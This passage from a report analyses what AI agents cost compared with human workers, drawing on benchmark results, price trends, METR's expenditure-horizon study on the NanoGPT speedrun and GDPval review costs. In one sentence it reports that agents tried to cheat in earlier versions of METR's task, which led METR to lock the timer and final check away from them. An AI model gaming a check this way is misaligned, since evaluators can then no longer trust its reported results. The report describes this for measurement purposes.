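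Checking work along the way could help more than any of this. If the agent can split a task into n equal parts and test each before starting the next, it has to repeat only the part that failed. If the risk of failure is constant throughout the task, the cost per success falls to r · t · 2^(t/(n·h)). In Stakenborg's example, a 24-hour task costs over $15,000 when attempted whole. Splitting it into twelve two-hour parts lowers the inference cost to about $590, or around $1,300 in total with her allowances for review and handovers. The human costs $3,600. These figures don't support the much smaller benefit she reports, with the agent still costing one to two times as much as the human.

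Stakenborg rightly notes that many valuable projects don't divide neatly. A failed attempt may still leave useful work behind, which would favour agents, but a reader of her post suggested that messier work would count against them. She also probably underestimates review costs, since her table appears to include about one review per success even when the agent needs many attempts.

The 5-hour half-life is also out of date. She was writing in February 2026, and by November the best model's horizon was about a working week. With a 40-hour half-life, a 40-hour task takes two attempts under any of the three curves. At her prices, two attempts cost about $1,900, less than a third of the human's pay, though newer models may cost more per step.

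### Open mathematics problems at $300 an attempt

Mathematics shows what retries can do when answers can be checked reliably. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and software then checks the result. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 or 72 hours of work, whichever comes first.

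Checking a proof with software takes almost no compute, but writing one that software can check may take a lot. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures, the 18-page written proof became 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of that length came from proving a known result that Lean's library lacked.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, estimate that the expected cost, including Astra's 66 failures, is roughly $10,000 per solution, over 40 times what the successful attempts cost.

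Even that figure depends on a price correction. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at about half the eventual rate, and failed attempts actually cost around $550 each. The team counted only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. With that solution included and the failures counted in full, the run cost about $37,000, or $12,000 per solution.

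According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is an average of $200 per problem, close to what Astra's successful attempts cost on Epoch AI's benchmark. If OpenAI left out failed attempts, its figure is a poor guide to the cost of solving the next problem.

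Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

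Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. It solved two of the 61 problems every time, three some of the time and the other 56 never. If it had had a 7% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 12 of them in three attempts each. Three failures are weak evidence about a single problem, but 172 failures are stronger evidence about the 56 as a group. If all 56 had the same chance of being solved per attempt, that chance was probably below 2%, and each solution would cost over $17,000 on average even at $300 an attempt.

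Longer runs seem to have mattered more than extra ones. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so a $300 limit would have cut all of those runs short. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then spent about another $200,000 to solve three more problems, or some $67,000 each. Part of that money went on solving the same problems again, and a better-planned search might have cost less. Nobody knows what people would charge to solve these problems, so we can't tell from these results whether Astra was cheaper.

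AI could still solve many of the problems that Astra failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Repeated failures by one model are therefore weak evidence about what a different model, or a much larger search, could solve.

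## How quickly a fixed capability becomes cheap enough

An agent that costs more than a person when it first completes a task may cost less than the person a year later. In that case, the high initial cost delays automation but doesn't prevent it, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the price of that capability falls.

Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord pointed out that his hourly costs came from models that were the best available at release, so they don't show what the same work costs once cheaper models can do it. Ord also expects prices to fall, so the dispute is mainly about how long the high costs will last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. Suppose rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. A year later, the job would cost $5,000 at the faster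 rate and $10,000 at the slower one. If a person would do it for $5,000, AI would match that price after 12 months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one.

Several kinds of progress lower the cost of a fixed capability. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a method called distillation. Better software produces more tokens from the same chip, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. Models also learn to reach an answer with less text, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

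Epoch AI's main example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell threefold. A threefold drop over eight months is about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

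The reply also questions Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In one study at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training method as with a common one. If developers can get more out of training, they can rely less on longer outputs for future progress, and costs at the frontier should rise more slowly.

### What a given benchmark score costs

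In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the fall more systematically. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices then available, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software projects).

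For each benchmark they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and logit(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches out scores close to 0% or 100%. The coefficient β₁ captures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ how the price of the same score changes each year. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cares about those two things would ignore the rest.

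| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The SWE-bench estimate uses 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. The rate also varied with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

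Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record scores required larger models and longer reasoning. This trend is less certain than the decline in prices, because only a handful of models set records on each benchmark.

How much slower progress is for a buyer on a fixed budget depends on the benchmark. On GPQA, logit scores of the best-value models rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after Gundlach and colleagues controlled for price, so about half of the progress accompanied higher spending. The figures were 2.6 and 2.2 on AIME, and 1.1 and 0.89 on SWE-bench. Most of the progress on these two benchmarks, which are the closest to the technical work in METR's tasks, was therefore available at a constant price.

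### Why the price measures disagree

Other estimates of the yearly decline range from almost none to 900-fold, largely because they measure different things. The highest come from Epoch AI's earlier work on token prices. For each of several benchmark scores, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that scored at least that high. Prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, and by 40-fold per year for GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions.

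The underlying prices fell unevenly, with almost all of the decline in the first 14 months. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By May 2024, a model with a better science score cost $0.13, and in December the cheapest such model cost $0.12.

The price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens an answer takes. If a new model charges a tenth as much per token but writes 30 times as many, each answer costs three times as much. Epoch AI concedes in its reply to Ord that these data aren't ideal, because they don't account for reasoning models and developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks.

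Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that prices fall much more slowly, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. But these rates are for market segments whose quality improves over time. An economy model sold in 2026 can do far more than one sold in 2023, so the price of a fixed capability should fall faster.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tries to hold quality constant across the whole market. He combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability scale and estimated how the list price of a token changed at a given level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% (a factor of 1.7) a year. Estimates that handle errors in the capability scale differently range from 29% to 59%.

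The prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year, so buyers had to switch models to get most of the savings. Half of the index's decline came in February and September 2025, when the cheaper new models included o3-mini and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's rate is lower partly because he averages over all models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value ones. This can't explain the whole difference, because the lowest token price among models above the January 2025 median of capability also fell only 1.6-fold a year, and among those above the 75th percentile 2.3-fold. But several models had already reached those levels by January 2025. If prices usually drop most steeply soon after a capability first appears, as they did for GPT-4's science score, the period Zhu studied may have begun after the steepest drop. An employer waiting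 for a new capability would be at the start of that decline.

For automation, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token, but Zhu has no clear result on the price per task. The August version of his *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that finding in November, and his three series now trend in different directions.

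| Starting month (all end in July 2026) | Yearly change in log price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The series also use different estimation windows, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months.

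A newer estimate by Epoch AI is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the report behind it, by Emberson and Roodman, tracks the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets since 2023. This is closer to what an employer would want to know. Zhu's per-task data can't confirm or refute the estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level.

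### How far these rates apply to long agent tasks

None of these figures measures the price of a day-long or week-long agent task. GPQA and AIME consist of self-contained questions with short answers. SWE-bench is the closest to agent work, but its estimate is the least precise.

Prices on long tasks could fall more slowly. A small distilled model may match a large one on exam questions but lose track of its work after a few million tokens. Epoch AI notes that distilled models seem more brittle, that benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities, and that models below a certain size may never be strong general agents. If only large models can do week-long tasks, small distilled models, one of the main sources of cheap capability, can't bring down the price of those tasks.

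On the other hand, the cost of running agents can fall in more ways than the cost of answering exam questions. A better agent makes fewer false starts, so it uses fewer tokens per attempt. The reliability gains that McFadyen and colleagues found should also matter most on long tasks, where failed runs make up much of the cost.

It therefore seems reasonable to assume that the cost of a fixed capability on agent tasks falls fivefold a year, or tenfold in a favourable case. That assumption is extrapolated from shorter tasks, and a fall of only two- or threefold wouldn't be surprising.

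### Turning a price gap into a delay

None of these works gives a formula for the delay, but one follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent first completes tasks of a certain length at time t, when the natural logarithm of its cost ratio (its cost relative to human pay) is r + g·t. Here r is the log ratio for tasks that agents first complete at time zero, and g is the yearly change in the starting log ratio as agents reach longer tasks.

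Once agents can do a task, its price begins to fall. If the log price falls by d each year and wages stay the same, the log cost ratio after a wait of D years is r + g·t − d·D. The agent costs the same as the human when this reaches zero, so

D = (r + g·t)/d

For a fivefold yearly fall, d = ln 5 = 1.61, and for a tenfold fall, d = ln 10 = 2.30. The tasks become affordable at

t + D = t · (1 + g/d) + r/d

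Two milestones that agents first reach a year apart therefore become affordable 1 + g/d years apart. The cost-parity horizon's doubling time is the capability doubling time multiplied by the same factor. With g = 0.475 and d = 1.386, the cost-parity horizon doubles every 9.4 months, as in the earlier example where costs double faster than horizons.

The next table assumes that horizons double every six months and that prices fall fivefold a year.

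| Starting cost ratio | Yearly change in starting ratio | Delay at the start | Delay two years later | Doubling time at cost parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 8.2 months | 8.2 months | 6 months |
| 3 | +50% | 8.2 months | 14.2 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.1 | None | None | None | 6 months |
| 0.1 | +50% | None | None | 6 months for 5.7 years, then 7.5 |

If g is zero, each new capability takes equally long to become affordable, so the affordable trend runs parallel to METR's, a fixed number of months behind. If g is positive, the affordable trend falls further and further behind. If r + g·t is negative, the agent is cheaper than a person from the day it can do the task. The formula then gives a negative delay, but the actual delay is zero because nobody can buy a capability before it exists.

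Ord and Greenblatt's disagreement is essentially about g. The 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in the cost of record benchmark runs can't settle it, because a benchmark's questions stay the same while tasks at the time horizon get longer and people are paid more to do them. If the cost of an agent task at the horizon did rise that fast, g would lie between −0.1 and 1.7 with horizons doubling every seven months, since human pay for such a task would grow 3.3-fold a year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, human pay would grow tenfold a year and g would lie between −1.2 and 0.6.

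### The gap at o3

Ord estimated that o3 costs $350 per hour of human work at its full 1.5-hour horizon, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The ratio is 2.9, and its natural logarithm is 1.07. Dividing by d gives the delay before o3 matches the engineer's cost, which is about 8 months if prices fall fivefold a year and 5.6 months if they fall tenfold.

| Price measure | Yearly fall | Time from $350 to $120 |
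|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens at GPT-4's science score | 40-fold | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, cheapest way to a given performance | 13-fold | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 7.7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 8.3 months |
| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | 20 months |
| Zhu, tokens at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 25 months |

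The gap closed sooner than most of these rates imply. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and, by Ord's reading, does two-hour tasks at about $120 an hour. A drop from $350 to $120 in four months is equivalent to a 25-fold drop per year, and GPT-5's tasks were longer.

This comparison depends on METR's guess at OpenAI's costs. If METR overstated both models' costs by the same factor, the proportional fall from o3 to GPT-5 is still correct. But if that factor was three, o3 never cost more than the engineer, and there was no delay before the capability became cheap enough. Prices also fall in steps, so two models released four months apart can't establish a yearly rate.

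Failed attempts lengthen the delay. At a 50% success rate, o3's cost per success doubles from $350 to $700 per human hour, which would take 13 months to reach $120 if costs fall fivefold a year, or 9 months if they fall tenfold. GPT-5's cost doubles from $120 to $240, so by this measure it hadn't reached parity after four months. But $350 is o3's cost at its most expensive operating point. At its best rate of $40 an hour, two attempts cost $80, less than the engineer, so many shorter tasks were affordable immediately.

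### Subsidies and scarce computing capacity

All these calculations use list prices, which may be above or below what it costs to run a model. Large customers may get discounts, and Zhu can't tell whether those discounts grew or shrank. Gundlach and colleagues dropped models with a price of zero, which they think were mostly promotional offers, but providers can also lose money on models priced above zero.

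A subsidy that covers a constant share of costs doesn't affect d, since it lowers earlier and later prices by the same factor, but it does make r look too low. If providers had been charging half their costs and then began charging the full amount, prices would double. For a capability that still costs more than human labor, that would add ln 2/d to the delay, or about five months when prices fall fivefold a year. Where agents cost a tenth of a wage, the doubled price would still be only a fifth of the wage, so there would be no delay.

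Open-weight models help separate technical progress from changes in profit margins, because any company can host them and competition should keep their prices near cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best-value prices of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on AIME. When they included proprietary models, prices fell 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold. They attribute the difference to competition cutting profit margins, which can't continue forever. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold fall each year to better algorithms. If margins stopped shrinking and the open-weight rate continued, the o3 gap would take a little over eight months to close.

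The clearest signs of subsidy are in subscriptions, which none of these price series covers. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's top plan stops earning a gross profit at around 5.7% utilisation, and Anthropic's at roughly 10%. Arize also reports that Anthropic introduced metered limits on agent use in June. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes secondhand from a vendor, but employers who judge the cost of agents by a flat monthly fee could face a large increase.

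Scarce computing capacity could slow the decline in prices even if models keep getting more efficient. When customers want more inference than providers can supply, prices depend on what the highest bidders will pay, and providers can keep efficiency gains as profit instead of lowering prices. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

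Supply is growing quickly too. According to a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, capacity for running agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. If algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given task to a third each year, and the two gains don't overlap, providers could do about 14 times as much of the same work each year as the year before. Demand would have to grow faster than that to push up the price of a fixed capability. It might, because agents are taking on longer tasks, which need more tokens.

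Zhu's index was flat in early 2026, which could reflect a shortage or just a few months without cheap new models. If a shortage slowed the yearly fall in prices from fivefold to twofold, a cost gap the size of o3's would take 18.5 months to close instead of 8. The effect would be larger if frontier costs were also rising relative to wages. If the ratio of AI cost to human cost when a capability first appears grew by 50% a year, horizons that double every six months would double at cost parity every 9.5 months with a twofold yearly fall in prices, instead of every 7.5 months with a fivefold one.

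## Comparing agents and people on the same budget

Researchers can also give an agent and a person the same budget and see which gets further, instead of converting the agent's bill into a share of a wage. In an early comparison of this kind, *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks and plotted both groups' scores against time and money. Agents led when the time budget was short, but people overtook them as it grew.

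The curves also crossed on PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, but neither team used the crossing point to rate agents. METR began doing so in July 2026 with a measure it calls the expenditure horizon.

### Where the two curves cross

METR's note on agent metrics defines the expenditure horizon as

expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

One way to compare an agent with a person is to find the largest budget x at which the agent's score, s_A(x), still matches or beats the person's, s_H(x). This requires knowing how both scores change with spending. An agent that speeds up a program by 1% for $1,000 is worth using if an engineer would charge $2,500 for the same gain, but not if the engineer would charge $500. The agent's score at a single budget isn't enough either, because spending another $1,000 might speed up the program by another 1% or not at all.

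The curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's. If the agent is ahead at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value, and evaluators could instead report the agent's own returns, such as dollars per 1% gain. METR thinks that if agents were ahead at every budget across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that as automated AI research.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for the crossing. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks quickly but reaches only a share λ. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share left on the tree is

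λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose an agent can reach 20% of the possible improvements, and its first run finds 90% of those, or 18% of the total. A second run can add at most another 2% of the total, whereas a person can also work on the 80% that the agent can't reach. So the agent may find more improvements than a person on a $1,000 budget but fewer on a $10,000 budget. This example ignores that a human discovery could put new improvements within the agent's reach.

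### What a 1% speedup costs in human work

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every run uses eight H100 GPUs and ends when the model's prediction error on held-out text falls to a set target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate how much work human progress took, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They gave detailed estimates for six records, which took 5 to 40 hours each. Together they took 142 hours and produced a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

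METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the human effort behind each record from the code changes, discussions and timing logs. In the prompt, METR warned it that work looks easier to someone who can already see the solution. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR scaled the model's average by 1.58, to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

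This rate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of work, while the model's estimate was about 7. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion that METR didn't count. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported.

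A straight line still seems a reasonable description of recent human progress. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% improvement cost about the same. The earliest records cost much less, around $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly importing techniques others had already developed.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

Public records don't contain enough data to plot the agents' curve. Four records credit AI agents alongside people, but METR (2026) notes that their teams disclosed neither the computing cost nor the number of failed attempts. For the July study, METR therefore ran six AI models itself, starting from record 78, a March 2026 program that trained the model in 85.56 seconds.

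Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. It could test its solutions as often as it liked, and the scaffold prompted it to continue when it tried to stop early. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR kept the timer and the final check in files the agents couldn't edit.

The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, although their own scores had appeared to improve.

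Some of the apparent gains came from noise. The same program takes slightly different times and reaches slightly different errors on each run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the best score will keep some that were just lucky. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. Opus 4.8's changes had seemed to save roughly 2% in total, but its final program was only about 1.5% faster than the starting program. GPT-5.5's apparent gain of 1.6% to 1.7% shrank to about 1%. Some of the shortfall may also come from changes whose benefits overlapped.

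The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes and would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. That leaves usable gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people would have produced for about $2,250 and $1,250 at METR's rate.

He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which the agent arrived at by examining how long each training step took. He rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the error was almost low enough. Much of the rest was tuning numerical settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by changing a few of these settings.

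### How much the human rate matters

The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated it for the two best models at three rates. Multiplying out each result gives the agent's speedup where the curves cross.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
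| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the human rate tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest rate GPT-5.5's horizon is slightly longer than Opus 4.8's. The $14,400 also exceeds the agent's spending limit, so METR presumably extended its curve by assuming that further spending would not improve the results.

The same rates could reflect different wages. If each 1% takes 16 hours, $1,000 per 1% is about $60 an hour and $10,000 is about $600. An employer who can hire skilled contributors cheaply and one bidding for scarce researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same runs.

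The speedup columns also show how much of the agent's capability is affordable. If a person charges $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8 can deliver 1.32% for no more than the person would charge, out of the 1.5% it reached in total. If it used its full budget, the last $6,700 bought less than 0.2%, while a person would have delivered about 2.7% for that money. At this price, the agent's ability would be the main limit, not cost. If a person charges $1,000 per 1%, only 0.12% is affordable, so cost would rule out most of what the agent can do.

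In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that the first situation is typical. In his view, an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, few tasks would have to wait for lower prices before being automated. But his note is a short draft with little systematic evidence. METR's newer agents were also still improving after thousands of dollars of spending, though each gain cost more than the last.

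### The scaffold, the starting point and newer models

METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient. The agents had continuous access to all 32 GPUs and ran many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A better set-up could have produced the same speedups for much less.

But lower costs alone would hardly change the horizon. If Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5% for free, the human line would still have matched it at $3,750, not far above the measured $3,300. The horizon would rise substantially only if the savings paid for further discoveries.

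Previous training could distort the result in either direction. When METR started agents from a much older record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and METR discarded those runs. No model showed knowledge of the records after number 78. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train models on the contest. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes training an agent on it with reinforcement learning, so such training is possible. A model trained this way might find improvements unusually fast, or find little because the starting program already contained what it had learned. Record 78 also incorporated some work by earlier agents, which probably left less for new ones to find.

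The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study omits Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers all three, but on a different track of the contest. Entrants on that track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimiser, the method that updates the model's weights. The company made 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used eight H200 GPUs and had no internet access.

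| Model | Steps needed (start: 3,290) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17% in just under nine days. This suggests that METR's results understate what the best agents can now do, but we can't calculate an expenditure horizon from it, because nobody has estimated what people spent on this track. At METR's early rate of $200 per 1%, a 17% gain would cost $3,400 in human work, and at the later rate about $43,000. The lower rate may be more accurate, because none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method and the successful ideas resembled published ones.

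Luck can also affect the results. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically ended up about 54 steps apart, or 1.6% of the starting number. This gap is larger than the speedup METR measured for any model, although gains were easier to find on this track. METR ran each model only once, so its ranking of Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 could change on a second run.

NanoGPT is also an unusually convenient problem. It has one agreed measure of success, a test takes under two minutes, and progress comes in many small steps. Much of AI research has no such measure, and a change to a frontier model may cost millions of dollars to test. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at improving prompts and scaffolds, where ideas cost little to test, than at the initial training of large models. The $3,300 expenditure horizon therefore can't be generalized to AI research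 as a whole, and the horizon could be higher or lower for other parts of it.

### Experiments, failures and checking

A fair comparison counts everything each side spends. METR counted the agents' GPU time but ignored the contributors', because each contributor had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. That is around $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 for labor, so including it would raise the human rate by less than a tenth.

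Agents' experiments can cost much more. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks, and the better one lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, that is about $7,000 for each 1% reduction in steps. The company used idle machines, so its actual cost may have been lower, but a lab with other uses for its GPUs would have to give up those uses.

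An agent can also save money by running fewer experiments. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent trying to improve the yield of a chemical reaction stopped after 23 experiments, while a human-directed campaign ran 50. The agent's campaign spent $110 on the model and cost 13% less overall, but it reached a yield of only 58.8%. The human-directed campaign had reached 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on materials as the agent's, and 70.9% by the end.

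The total should also include rejected work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write training tasks for other models and divided each agent's full spending by the number of usable tasks. The cost ranged from $4.81 to $27.69 per usable task, and it differed by a factor of 2.3 between two agents with almost the same quality score. On the human side, METR's interviews included the contributors' failed ideas, but METR couldn't count people who tried the speedrun and never set a record.

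For office work, checking can cost far more than the agent. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared OpenAI models with professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86. If the professional redoes every task on which the model's work isn't good enough, the expected cost is

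M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of review, H the cost of human work and w the rate at which graders preferred the model's work to a professional's. The table shows how many times cheaper this was than using the professional alone. In the last column, the professional keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Counting only the model's cost | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
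|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional before counting review and rework, but only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper after. With those costs included, GPT-4o costs more than it saves. At these prices, a model is worth trying only if it wins more than about 24% of the time, the cost of a reviewed attempt divided by the cost of human work. Even a model that always won would be only about four times cheaper than a professional, because someone would still have to review its work.

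A larger inference budget could easily pay for itself. GPT-5 costs about $0.76 per task, and each additional percentage point in its win rate saves $3.61 of human work. Spending five times as much on inference would add about $3.04 per task, which would be worthwhile if it raised the win rate by a single point.

The choice of wage matters less for GDPval than for NanoGPT. GDPval's figures imply about $54 an hour, which Patwardhan and colleagues think is too low for such experienced people. But a higher wage raises the cost of both doing the work and reviewing it, so the ratios for review and rework barely change.

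Some other omissions understate GPT-5's advantage, and others overstate it. A professional's work often needs review too, and adding $86 for this review would raise GPT-5's advantage with one try from 1.18 to about 1.24. But graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, or just under 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed all of these mistakes, an average loss of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the savings from using the model once. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out the context for itself.

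### When to stop paying the agent

An employer doesn't have to choose between an agent and a person for the whole budget. It can pay the agent while the agent is the better buy and then switch. METR's alternative measure, the cost saving, is the most money an employer can save this way. The metrics note defines it as

cost saving = max over x of {s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x}

The first term is what a person would charge to match the agent's result, and x is what the agent spent to get it. A hypothetical agent shows how this differs from the expenditure horizon. As before, a person charges $2,500 per 1%.

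| Agent's spending | Speedup | Human cost of the same speedup | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | $2,750 | $1,750 |
| $2,000 | 1.3% | $3,250 | $1,250 |
| $3,500 | 1.4% | $3,500 | $0 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,500, but among these options the employer does best to stop spending on the agent at $1,000. The next $1,000 would buy only another 0.2% improvement from the agent, compared with 0.4% from a person. The cost saving at that point is $1,750, half the expenditure horizon. If the agent found all its improvements almost immediately, the cost saving would nearly equal the expenditure horizon.

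A cheaper scaffold affects the best saving more than the horizon. If the hypothetical agent achieved the same results at a fifth of the cost, its best saving would rise from $1,750 to at least $2,850, but its horizon would stay at $3,500 if it found nothing more.

The calculation assumes that a person can continue at the old rate after the agent has finished. This holds exactly in the apple-picking model, because a person always finds the same proportion of what is left with the same effort. In practice, the agent may have already made the easy improvements that people would have found next, leaving them harder ones. Its code may also be more difficult for them to build on.

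### People working with agents

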